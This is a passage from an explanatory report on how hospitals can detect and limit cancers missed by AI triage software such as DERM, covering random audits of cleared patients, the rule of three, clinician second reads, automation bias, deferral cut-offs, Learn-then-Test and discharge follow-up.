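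The correction assumes that, within each group, tested patients are as likely to have the disease as untested ones. That assumption fails for the 40 patients who returned to the skin clinic, because they came back with a lesion that had changed. Three of the 40 (7.5%) had cancer. Applying that rate to all 3,978 cleared patients gives about 298 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 66%, which is much further from the true sensitivity than the uncorrected figure.

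If the hospital recorded why it tested some patients and not others, statisticians can adjust for those reasons. Including age in the heart scan analysis, for example, raises the corrected sensitivity to 84.0%. But statisticians cannot adjust for a doctor's unrecorded hunch. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the negative predictive value is also unreliable in that case.

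A hospital can avoid the problem by testing a random sample of cleared patients. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe a design in which reviewers check every flagged patient and a random sample of the cleared ones. Each miss in the sample then represents a known number of misses among all cleared patients. They developed the design for software that searches medical records, where clinicians check patients' charts, but the same arithmetic applies to a skin clinic.

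### What a 5% check can find

Suppose the hospital randomly picks 5% of its 3,978 cleared patients, or 199 people, and determines whether each has cancer. Each missed cancer it finds represents about 20 in the whole group. The table shows the possible results when the true number of missed cancers is 30 and the true sensitivity is 95%.

| Missed cancers found | Chance of this result | Estimated total missed | Estimated sensitivity |
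|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 20 | 96.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 40 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 13% | 60 | 90.5% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 80 or more | 87.7% or less |

About one hospital in five would find no missed cancers and might conclude that its software misses none, while another would find three and might switch off the same software. Cronin and Vickers warn about this instability with a 500-patient example, in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

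Checking more patients makes the sensitivity estimate more precise, but only slowly. With 199 checks, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, according to a simplified version of Tang and colleagues' planning formula. Narrowing it to 2.5 points would take about 1,250 checks, covering nearly a third of everyone the software had sent home. Those checks would take dermatologists more than 400 hours, at the 20 minutes Skin Analytics allows for a face-to-face case.

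### The rule of three

A check that finds no misses still sets a limit on how common they can be. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* checks with no misses, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

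For the hospital that found no cancers in 199 checks, the limit is 1.5%, or about 60 missed cancers among its 3,978 cleared patients. To show that fewer than 0.5% of cleared patients have cancer, it would need 600 checks that find no cancer. In this example it would almost certainly fail, because the true rate is 0.75% and 600 checks would find four or five cancers on average.

The rule also shows why finding no missed cancers in a small group of patients is weak evidence. Suppose a company reports that its software missed none of 20 cancers in people with black or brown skin. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples larger than 30, so this case needs the exact formula. It puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 14%, which means the software could be missing about one cancer in seven in this group.

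A single hospital can't easily collect a larger sample. If people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for at most 1 in 200 of the UK's skin cancers, a sample that includes 20 of their cancers would need at least 4,000 skin cancers in total, or about 67,000 urgent referrals. The data therefore have to come from many hospitals, and they have to include cancers found without the software's help. A hospital that finds cancers only in patients the software flagged will never record a miss.

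### No recorded misses among 1,783 patients

A count of zero missed cancers can be hard to interpret. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a 2023 study of DERM at two NHS trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk, reported that no patient discharged after a DERM assessment had later returned to the service with cancer in the same lesion. It called this a service sensitivity of "100% to date", but the count would not have included patients who had gone elsewhere.

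In a commentary under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) questioned another result from the study. The later version of DERM had marked 1,783 patients as suitable for discharge, and the study recorded no cancers among them. If a conclusive test had cleared all 1,783, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 1 in 600. Instead, a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics reviewed the cases and decided whether to discharge each patient or refer them to the hospital.

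Anderson and colleagues also noticed that the share of referrals with a recorded cancer fell between the two versions of DERM, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A new version can't change how many patients have cancer. They concluded that many cancers in the later period were missing from the data, probably because patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

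Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), three of whom worked for Skin Analytics, replied in *Response* that the study had not counted waiting patients as benign. They accepted that some outcomes were missing and that more missed cancers might emerge, but pointed out that DERM's sensitivity was also high in the earlier period, when the data were more complete.

The effect of the missing results depends on who was waiting. DERM had probably flagged most of the patients waiting for a biopsy, and their cancers would count as successes. The important exceptions are patients whom DERM cleared but the company's dermatologist sent on, because any cancer among them would be a miss. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledged that a clinician who judges a lesion benign without a biopsy may be wrong. Based on the accuracy of teledermatology, they expected about 1 in 20 cancers to be labelled benign this way.

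*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of DERM at a hospital department in north-west England. It followed 1,230 lesions, but its sensitivity of 95.3% comes from only the 353 with a biopsy result. Specificity was 21%, compared with 45% to 73% in other studies. A low figure is expected, because most of the harmless lesions in the calculation looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

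Earnshaw and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not fully capture DERM's sensitivity when it works alone. Dermatologists reviewed the images in 311 cases for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, and their reviews led to the discovery of four cancers that DERM had labelled benign. The dermatologists discharged 231 of the 311 cases. If even 1% of those had cancer, DERM would have missed two or three more.

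### A random audit of cleared conversations

A German study published in September 2026 audited a chatbot's answers and checked a random sample of those that software had cleared. It shows how many errors a service can miss if it reviews only what its software flags. Because the study didn't examine referrals, it provides no estimate of how often triage software wrongly excludes patients.

Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied jAImes, a public chatbot that answers questions about the disease. They had a separate AI model rate all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use. It rated 1,803 as good, 224 as partially adequate and eight as inadequate. The team then reviewed all 224 conversations that the model had flagged or a user had complained about. Specialists examined 45 of these more closely and confirmed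 five critical failures.

The team also drew 100 of the "good" conversations at random, and two experienced neurologists read 50 each. Four of the 100 contained critical errors (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). In one, the chatbot inappropriately recommended the drug memantine for Parkinson's disease dementia. In a second, it mistook one Parkinson's drug for another.

If 4% of all 1,803 "good" conversations had critical errors, that would be about 72 conversations, with an interval of 29 to 177. Even the lower end is several times the five failures found by reviewing flagged conversations. Lange and colleagues caution against combining the two results into an overall rate, because the reviews covered different sets of conversations.

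A sample of 100 is too small to rule out rarer failures. Three of the five failures in the flagged conversations involved users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and in one of these the chatbot offered no crisis contacts. The random sample contained no such failures, but by the rule of three they could still occur in up to 3% of the "good" conversations, or about 54.

The neurologists in the study each read different conversations, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed. Some conversations may have come from the same user, which would make the interval too narrow. Because users were anonymous, the team could not warn them or find out whether any had followed the bad advice.

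### Random checks, borderline checks and registries

To count the patients its software wrongly cleared, a hospital can check a random sample of cleared patients, focus on those who scored just below the cut-off, or match its records against a cancer registry.

| | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | An appointment for each patient checked, most of whom are well | Weeks | Most individual missed patients, and cancers the checking clinician also overlooks |
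| Checks weighted towards borderline scores | The same per patient, but fewer checks per cancer found | Weeks | Cancers with very low scores, unless the hospital checks some of those too |
| Linkage to a cancer registry | Little per patient once the link exists | Months or years | Cancers nobody has diagnosed yet, and diseases other than cancer |

Checking borderline patients is the best way to find missed patients quickly, provided the software's errors are mostly near the cutoff. Suppose 24 of the 30 missed cancers are among the 978 cleared patients with the highest scores, and the other six are among the remaining 3,000. If the hospital spends all 199 checks on the borderline group, it will find about five cancers on average, compared with 1.5 from 199 random checks, but it will learn nothing about the other 3,000 patients.

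To estimate the total, the hospital has to check some patients in both groups and weight the results. The best division here is about 105 checks in the borderline group and 94 in the other. These checks would find nearly three cancers on average and give an estimate about a fifth more precise than random checks would.

Tang and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample and concentrating on higher scores only if the sample suggests this will help. In their simulations, this approach made estimates more precise when missed cases were concentrated at certain levels of risk, but helped little when the score was a poor guide to which patients had been missed. Software can also report high confidence in wrong answers, as the psychiatric chatbots did for every emergency they underrated. Every cleared patient therefore needs some known chance of being checked, however low the score.

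The national cancer registry, which NICE suggests using for DERM, would cover every cleared patient. Its main drawback is delay, as with interval cancers in breast screening, so a hospital that relied only on the registry could use faulty software for a year or more before the misses showed up. Registry data may also be weakest for basal cell carcinoma, which accounted for three of the four misses in Earnshaw's study. Thomas and colleagues note that this cancer is less well reported than other skin cancers and that national NHS data on it have only recently become available.

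Researchers also have to decide how long after the all-clear a cancer still counts as a miss. If the period is too short, they leave out patients who were slow to return, and if it is too long, they include cancers that developed after the software assessed the patient. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a study of software that reads prostate scans, handles a similar choice by matching scans to laboratory results within three months, then repeating the analysis with limits of six and 12 months. A registry study of triage could do the same and report how much the result changed.

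Treating the absence of a registered cancer as proof of health creates another bias, because cleared patients are then tested less rigorously than flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Checking a random sample of cleared patients reduces the problem if they get the same test as flagged ones, but few hospitals would want to biopsy hundreds of apparently harmless moles. Examining these patients face to face is a reasonable compromise.

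### Retraining on the cases that were tested

Missing outcomes can also affect the next version of the software, because developers train it on new cases with known diagnoses, and most of those come from patients the current version flagged.

Suppose hospitals assess 1,000 lesions of an unusual pale type, 40 of which are cancer. The software flags 200 of them, including 10 cancers, and clears 800, including 30 cancers. If the developer treats every cleared lesion as benign, the training data will show 10 cancers in 1,000 pale lesions, a rate of 1% instead of 4%. The next version will therefore underestimate the risk of pale lesions and clear more of them. Fewer of the cancers will then be recorded, so the training data for the version after that will be even less accurate.

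Leaving out the cleared patients avoids those false labels but doesn't correct the error. The 10 cancers that the software caught may have had some other warning sign, such as a dark spot. Retraining on them would then make the software better at recognising pale cancers with dark spots, but the 30 without them would be missing from the training data. Tests on data that also leaves out cleared patients would show an improvement.

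Earnshaw and colleagues recommend feeding laboratory diagnoses back into DERM in place of clinicians' diagnoses, because the dermatologists in their study named the exact condition only 61.6% of the time. Laboratory diagnoses are more accurate, but they exist only for lesions that someone chose to biopsy. Training on them alone would remove some wrong labels but also make the set of patients more selective.

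NHS England describes DERM as a fixed algorithm, meaning it does not retrain itself as it works. The risk of entrenching an error therefore arises when the company builds a new version, though these studies show no sign that an update has done this. A developer can reduce the risk by adding randomly checked patients to the training data and giving them extra weight, because each one represents many others. A 5% check of the 800 cleared pale lesions would find only one or two of the 30 cancers, so the developer would need to pool checks from many hospitals or add cancers found through a registry. The developer should also keep some of the random checks out of training, to test the new version on patients the old one sent home.

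## Clinician review before a patient is turned away

Auditing cleared patients reveals missed cancers only after those patients have gone home. A hospital can also have a clinician check some or all of the software's proposed discharges before they take effect. The four main ways of doing this differ in which cases the clinician checks.

| Procedure | What a clinician checks | Which mistakes get through |
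|---|---|---|
| Second read | Every case the software clears | Cancers the reader also overlooks |
| Compulsory review for named groups | Cleared cases in those groups | All misses in other groups |
| Deferral | Cases the software scores as uncertain | Mistakes the software makes confidently |
| Disagreement review | Cases on which the software and a first clinician differ | Mistakes they both make |

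### A second read of every discharge

The most detailed counts come from the 2023 study of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk. In that study, the company's dermatologist could overturn a proposed discharge and send the case to the hospital's own dermatologists. NICE cites the study for its figure that 40% to 50% of proposed discharges were overturned, but the counts in Thomas and colleagues (2023) give a slightly wider range.

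| Site and version of DERM | Proposed discharges | Overturned | Cancers found among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, earlier version | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, earlier version | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, later version | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, later version | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |

In total, the second readers checked 3,344 cases, overturned 1,317 discharges and found 12 cancers, or one for every 279 cases checked. The earlier version had cleared all 12, although some outcomes for the later version were missing. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 476 of the 1,317 patients. The dermatologists sometimes had better photographs than the second readers, who saw only smartphone images, which may explain some of the second readers' caution.

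Nobody tested the 2,027 patients whom both DERM and the second reader cleared for discharge, so the number of cancers the second reader missed is unknown.

NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity was 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%. They based this on a report by the consultancy Edge Health. According to Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report*, NHS England commissioned the report, which used data on more than 33,000 lesions.

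In the example of 10,000 referrals, a second read would mean checking all 3,978 cleared patients. If this raised sensitivity to 98%, it would find 18 more of the 600 cancers and leave 12 undetected. If readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges, they would bring back roughly 1,600 to 2,000 patients. Each extra cancer found would therefore require about 220 reads and bring back 90 to 110 patients.

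This calculation takes the gain in sensitivity from the Edge Health report, the overturn rate from two hospital trusts, and the number of cleared patients from the company's economic model. No single hospital has reported these results.

The combined figures also raise doubt about how much the reader's skill contributes. Dermatologists would catch an estimated 18 of the 30 missed cancers, while recalling 40% to 50% of the cleared patients at random would catch 12 to 15. The combined figures come from different data and may not be comparable. Even so, a high overturn rate alone does not show that a hospital's second readers are good at spotting cancer.

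A second read can still be worthwhile. Ignoring the reading time, bringing back 90 to 110 patients for each cancer makes sense if missing a cancer is more than about 110 times as bad as an unneeded appointment. A committee that put the ratio at 200 would approve. But at the 10 minutes Skin Analytics allows for a teledermatology case, the reads would take about 660 hours, and NICE was uncertain how a second read would affect dermatologists' capacity.

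In a Taiwanese study of mouth cancer screening, specialists found four high-risk lesions that software had not marked for referral. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how three specialists reviewed every usable photograph from 602 people. The software had given 12 of the 16 high-risk lesions a red label, meaning referral to a specialist. The other four were among 3,932 findings without a red label. The specialists could see the software's labels as they worked, so they may have overlooked other high-risk lesions that it had marked as harmless.

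### Compulsory review for named groups

A hospital can reduce the number of second reads by requiring them only for patients on whom the software's accuracy is least certain. For example, NICE's conditions require a clinician to review the images of every patient with black or brown skin.

A second read of the lesions DERM clears in patients with the darkest skin would add little work. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour accounted for 94 of the 4,763 lesions with a recorded skin type, or 2%. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 harmless lesions in this group. If 2% of the 10,000 referrals came from these patients, the hospital would need about 90 second reads, instead of 3,978 for all skin types.

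But the rule works only if staff record the patient's skin colour. In this study recording it was optional, and staff left it out for 3,808 of the 8,571 lesions (44%). If a hospital applied NICE's condition to records like these, some of the patients the condition was meant to protect would go home without a review. The hospital could avoid this by requiring a second read whenever the skin type is blank. The clinical experts who advised NICE also wanted future studies to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which is more accurate than the Fitzpatrick scale.

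The review is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown how many missed cancers it would catch. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are less accurate when they assess lesions in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. The company has an interest in making this argument, but if the claim is right, the second reader may miss some of the same cancers as the software. The study included only one basal cell carcinoma in patients with the two darkest skin types, which is too few to show whether this happens.

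### An expert for disagreements

In the third procedure, the software and a clinician each assess the patient, and an expert decides only when they disagree. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for women with ovarian tumours. Expert ultrasound examiners are scarce, and doctors avoid biopsies because a biopsy can spread a malignant tumour.

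The researchers collected images from 20 centres in eight countries. They tested the software on each centre's patients after training it only on data from the other centres, which is a stricter test than mixing data from all the centres. They also had 33 experts and 33 non-experts assess images from 2,660 patients, all of whom later had surgery that established the diagnosis.

In current practice, a non-expert examines the patient and refers her to an expert if the tumour looks malignant or the diagnosis is uncertain, so no expert checks a confident but wrong diagnosis of "benign". Under the proposed procedure, such a case would go to an expert if the software gave a different result. The table converts the study's results into numbers per 1,000 patients, of whom 408 would have a malignant tumour.

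| | Current practice | Software and non-expert, with an expert for disagreements | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to an expert | 520 | 190 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Malignant tumours missed | 107 | 58 | 62 |
| Specificity | 87.9% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Benign tumours called malignant | 71 | 88 | 75 |

Disagreement review reduced expert referrals by 63% and nearly halved missed cancers, with a modest increase in false alarms. On these numbers, it is the most promising of the four procedures. But the software alone did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the software. The better reason to keep the clinicians is that they might notice if the software began to fail.

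The procedure can't correct a mistake that the software and the first examiner both make. If the software, the non-experts and the experts had made their mistakes independently, the simulated sensitivity would have been about 92%. It was six points lower, which suggests that all three tend to miss the same tumours.

The simulation used stored images, mostly taken by experienced examiners, from a group in which 41% of tumours were malignant. Results could be worse in an ordinary clinic, where less experienced staff would take the images. The non-experts gave their answers without seeing the software's. If an examiner in a real clinic saw the software's answer first and went along with it, there would be no disagreement to send to the expert.

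### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the software's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

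When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures do not show how often radiologists would follow a mistake in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong. Software that clears patients usually makes far fewer mistakes, so a second reader has fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to doubt it.

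In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and read them again at least six weeks later with results from a real software product. With the software, the radiologists found 284 of the 379 cancers, down from 307, because they missed 39 that they had found the first time and found only 16 that they had missed. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, which means they marked many fewer healthy women for recall.

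After seeing the software's results, the readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. The readers were more likely to dismiss a subtle sign, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, than an obvious one. A second reader of cleared cases is also looking for cancers that the software did not consider suspicious.

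The mix of cases also affected the radiologists. When doctors first read these mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, they found 61% of the cancers. The radiologists in the study found 81% without the software, probably because they gradually realised that the list contained many cancers. In the skin cancer example, only 1 in 133 cleared patients has cancer, so a second reader could stop expecting to find any. A hospital could mix known cancers into the reading list, which would help keep readers alert and measure how many they catch.

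Clinicians sometimes overrule software. The second readers of DERM's cases overturned more than a third of its discharges. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study whose participants were mostly nurses, found that they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. A second reader whose stated job is to catch mistakes may be more sceptical than someone using the software as an aid. A hospital therefore has to measure how its own reviewers behave.

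### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

The simplest protection is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the software's, though they can still change it afterward. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays first and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

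Having clinicians judge a case before they see the software's result is more useful if that first judgment can affect the referral. A hospital could refer every patient the clinician first wanted to refer, or send the case to a third person if the clinician then changed their mind to agree with the software. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, recalling every woman selected in either reading, with or without the software, would have caught 323 of the 379 cancers, compared with 284 when only the reading with software counted. It would also have meant recalling at least 124 healthy women instead of 53.

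Reviewers also need enough time to disagree, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to software when its answer is hard to check. A dermatologist with one minute and a blurred photograph can do little except agree or send the patient back as a precaution. More time would help most if the reviewer could use it to request a better photograph or telephone the patient. The same paper reports that showing the software's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

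Finally, the hospital can record why a reviewer overrode the software or deferred to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision, and examining changes from correct to incorrect as well as the improvements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists said they changed their ratings because they had overlooked a finding that the software pointed out, while others said they trusted the software more than themselves. An overlooked finding is a good reason to change a rating, but trusting the software over one's own judgment is a warning sign, and the hospital can't tell which occurred unless the reason is recorded.

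These records help a hospital detect automation bias, though nobody has shown that keeping them reduces it. They could make it worse if reviewers have to give a reason only when they override the software, because agreeing would then be less work. Requiring a reason whenever a reviewer's final decision differs from their first one would be better.

### Two cut-offs and the zone between them

In the remaining procedure, deferral, the software decides the clearer cases and leaves the uncertain ones to a clinician. It needs two cut-offs, *a* and *b*, for the patient's estimated risk *p*:

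- **Clear** the patient if *p* is below *a*.
- **Defer** to a clinician if *p* is at least *a* but below *b*.
- **Refer** to the specialist if *p* is *b* or higher.

The costs used earlier to set a single cut-off can also set these two. The expected cost is still *p* × c_FN for clearing a patient and (1 − *p*) × c_FP for referring one. Let *r* be the cost of a clinician's check, and suppose for now that the clinician is always right. Deferral is then the cheapest choice when

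*r* / c_FN < *p* < 1 − *r* / c_FP

Suppose an unneeded appointment carries a loss of 1, a missed case 200 and a clinician's check 0.2. The service should then clear patients below a 0.1% risk, refer those above 80% and defer everyone in between to a clinician. The middle range is very wide because the check carries such a small loss and we assume it is never wrong.

Real clinicians make mistakes, so suppose instead that the clinician refers 45% of healthy patients and misses 40% of those with cancer, as in the second-read example. For a patient with a 0.5% risk, deferral now has an expected loss of about 1.05, compared with about 1 for either clearing or referring. Deferral would not have the lowest expected loss at any level of risk, so the middle zone would disappear. The loss values are invented, but the result shows that deferral is worthwhile only if the clinician is good at telling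 which uncertain patients have cancer.

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant on lung nodules, small growths seen on chest scans. A large language model processed a written description of each nodule and produced a confidence rating. The researchers converted that rating into a calibrated probability of cancer and deferred the case if the probability was close to 50%. The model settled 76.5% of cases. Another AI model acted as the "specialist" for the rest, so no clinician took part.

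A zone for clinician review centred on 50% makes sense if a missed cancer is as bad as a false alarm, but it could be dangerous for referrals. If the zone ran from 20% to 80%, the software would clear a patient with a 19% chance of cancer without a clinician's check. A service that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm would need to set the lower cut-off far below 20%.

### Learn-then-Test

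The lower cut-off matters most for wrongful exclusion, because no clinician checks the patients below it. If a developer tries enough cut-offs on past cases, some unsafe ones will look safe by luck, and the developer may choose one of them when picking the cut-off that clears the most patients with an acceptable miss rate. Learn-then-Test is a statistical method for avoiding this.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, applied it to 5,037 intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. In these data, 71% of the alarms were false. Their software estimated the probability that each alarm was genuine, then kept the alarm, silenced it or deferred it for review. Silencing a genuine alarm is the equivalent of clearing a patient who has cancer. The method has four steps:

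1. List the candidate rules in advance. The researchers listed 59 cut-offs for the probability. In a second version, they combined these with 15 cut-offs for the reliability of the signal, which made 885 rules.
2. Test each rule on labelled cases that the software has not trained on. For each rule, count the alarms it would silence and how many of those were genuine. Then calculate an upper confidence limit for the true share that are genuine.
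3. Correct for testing many rules. To keep the overall chance of approving an unsafe rule at 5% or less, divide 5% by the number of rules. With 885 rules, each one has to pass at a level of about 0.006%.
4. Keep only the rules whose upper limit is within a chosen budget, such as 5%. From these, pick the rule that silences the most false alarms. If no rule passes, silence nothing.

With the correction, each rule needs more evidence to pass as the number of rules grows. With a 5% budget, a single rule could pass after silencing 59 alarms, none of them genuine. It would need 138 such alarms if it were one of 59 rules, and 191 if it were one of 885.

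Syed and Yasaei tested the approved rules on 482 other alarms, 137 of them genuine. They trained the software three times from different random starting points and used the 59-rule list. In the worst of the three runs, the chosen rule silenced 256 of the 345 false alarms and three of the genuine ones. On average, the runs silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones.

In a separate set of 15 runs, the researchers tried going without the correction and chose the highest cut-off that had stayed within the 5% budget on past cases. That cut-off exceeded the budget on new cases in two-thirds of the runs, while the rules that passed Learn-then-Test stayed within it every time.

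A long list of candidate rules can nevertheless make it less likely that any rule is approved. In a stricter version of the test, which used separate data to choose a rule and to check it, the 885-rule list produced an approved rule in only one of the 15 runs, compared with seven for a list of 30 rules. The reliability score added hundreds of candidates without improving the results. With a budget of 2%, no rule passed in any of the 15 runs.

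The budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, but it doesn't limit the share of all genuine alarms that the rules silence. When the researchers raised the budget from 5% to 10%, the rules went from silencing 105 (2%) of the 4,323 genuine alarms to silencing 690 (16%). They still met the budget because they silenced so many false alarms. A hospital that used this method to clear patients would therefore also need to limit the share of all cancers that are missed.

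Testing a rule for clearing patients would also require the true diagnosis for the patients it would clear, which hospitals rarely have. Experts had labelled every alarm in Syed and Yasaei's data. If a skin clinic tested 59 rules and wanted fewer than 1 in 200 cleared patients to have cancer, even a rule that missed no cancers would have to clear about 1,400 patients with known outcomes before it could pass.

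### Why the guarantee is only an average

Learn-then-Test limits the error rate across all cases a rule clears, but the rate in one group can be much higher. About 6% of the alarms in Syed and Yasaei's 15 runs came without a usable pulse or blood pressure signal. Among the silenced alarms in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all signals were present. The group's error rate exceeded the 5% limit in two of the three sets of runs, while the overall rate stayed within it.

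The overall rate was 3.1% because few of the silenced alarms came from the riskier group. If that group made up half of the silenced alarms at another hospital, the rate would be about 5.2%, which is over the budget, even if the rule and its error rate in each group stayed the same. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies once the mix changes.

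It also assumes that the cases are independent, which was not strictly true here because many alarms came from the same recording and probably the same patient. The researchers ran an additional check that accounted for this, and the same rules passed, but they describe the check as approximate.

When the patient mix differs, a hospital can test the rule again on local patients and stop using it if it fails. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, built this check into software that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, proposes a diagnosis and scores whether it has gathered enough evidence. The hospital provisionally accepts the half of cases with the highest scores and calculates a lower confidence limit for the share of those diagnoses that are correct. If the limit is below 95%,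 the software repeats each consultation five times and accepts only diagnoses on which the repeats agree. If the limit for those diagnoses is also below 95%, every case goes to a clinician.

A single consultation was enough for 551 common acute cases, and 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. Cases of acute abdominal pain needed the five repeats. The software failed both tests on cases from a wide range of specialties and on liver cancer records with the scan results removed, so all of those cases went to clinicians, as they should when the software can't handle them. But a 95% target would allow 1 in 20 accepted diagnoses to be wrong, which is far too many for a service that sends people home after a cancer referral. The test also protects only patients like those in the latest local sample, so the hospital has to repeat it when its patients or equipment change.

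If a rule is weak only for one known group, a hospital can keep it for everyone else and send that group's cases to a clinician. Syed and Yasaei note that leaving on all alarms that come without a pulse or blood pressure signal would have little downside, because there are so few of them. A separate rule for the group would be harder to test, since a small group rarely has enough labelled cases for any rule to pass the test.

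## Finding and recalling missed patients afterwards

Some patients with cancer will go home even after a clinician has checked the software's decision. A hospital can use written advice, reminders and planned reviews to reach some of them while the disease is still easy to treat. Registries and incident reports usually reveal a miss only after another doctor has diagnosed the patient, so they can protect later patients but can't prevent that patient's delay.

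### The discharge letter and the text message

Patients who leave the DERM pathway without a face-to-face appointment get written advice on what to do if the lesion changes or they are still worried, according to Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024). Their GPs also get the advice, and each hospital trust can adapt the wording. For autonomous discharges, Edge Health expected Skin Analytics to supply the letter or write it with the trust.

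In the NHS England blog post *Exploring the future*, Julia Schofield, a dermatologist who advises the organisation, says she considers it essential that patients whose lesions AI has judged benign get detailed information about checking their skin, followed by a text six months after discharge. The text should prompt them to check the lesion and explain how to come back. Her post is not formal guidance. In 2024, one of the three NHS services that Edge Health interviewed was planning to try such messages.

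The letter should also name the lesion that DERM assessed. Otherwise, a man whose shoulder mole gets the all-clear may think the hospital has checked all his skin. Edge Health suggests including DERM's diagnosis in the discharge information, which would also put it in the GP's records. If the man later develops a melanoma on that shoulder, his GP can see that software had cleared the mole and report the miss.

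Edge Health found 24 lesions that patients brought back after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged them. Eleven were cancers: one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Patients came back after 16 months on average, so a single reminder at six months would have reached most of them long before they returned. Someone who saw no change in a mole at six months may have stopped checking by month 16. A second reminder a year after the first would cost very little.

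Some of these cancers may not have been misses, because the lesions may have changed after discharge. For example, a biopsy at the first visit of the lesion later diagnosed as melanoma found only actinic keratosis, a condition that can turn into cancer.

The 24 cases also can't show what share of patients act on the advice, because they exclude anyone who went to another hospital or never came back. A trust could find out by sending the text to a randomly chosen half of its discharged patients and comparing how many in each half return and how many of those have cancer.

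### Who is least likely to come back

A text message helps only if the hospital has the right number and the patient can read the message, see the lesion and get an appointment. An elderly man who lives alone, for example, can't easily check a mole on his back.

Martha's Rule, a scheme that lets hospital patients and their families request an urgent review, offers some evidence on who struggles to raise concerns. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* summarises an interim evaluation at three hospitals, which found barriers for people who were isolated, older, disabled or cognitively impaired. It also found them for people with poor literacy or limited English, and for those from ethnic minorities and lower socio-economic groups. In a survey of 2,047 members of the public, 32% had heard of the scheme, and people with a higher education were four times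 as likely to know about it.

Despite lower awareness, the most deprived group accounted for 26.1% of calls about acute deterioration, compared with 14.5% for the least deprived. This may be because more of the poorer patients were seriously ill.

Discharged patients have to notice a problem and make the call themselves, while hospital patients have staff nearby who can call for them. The same groups therefore probably find it at least as hard to return after an all-clear. A hospital could telephone these patients or book them a repeat photograph instead of relying on a text message.

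### When a GP asks again

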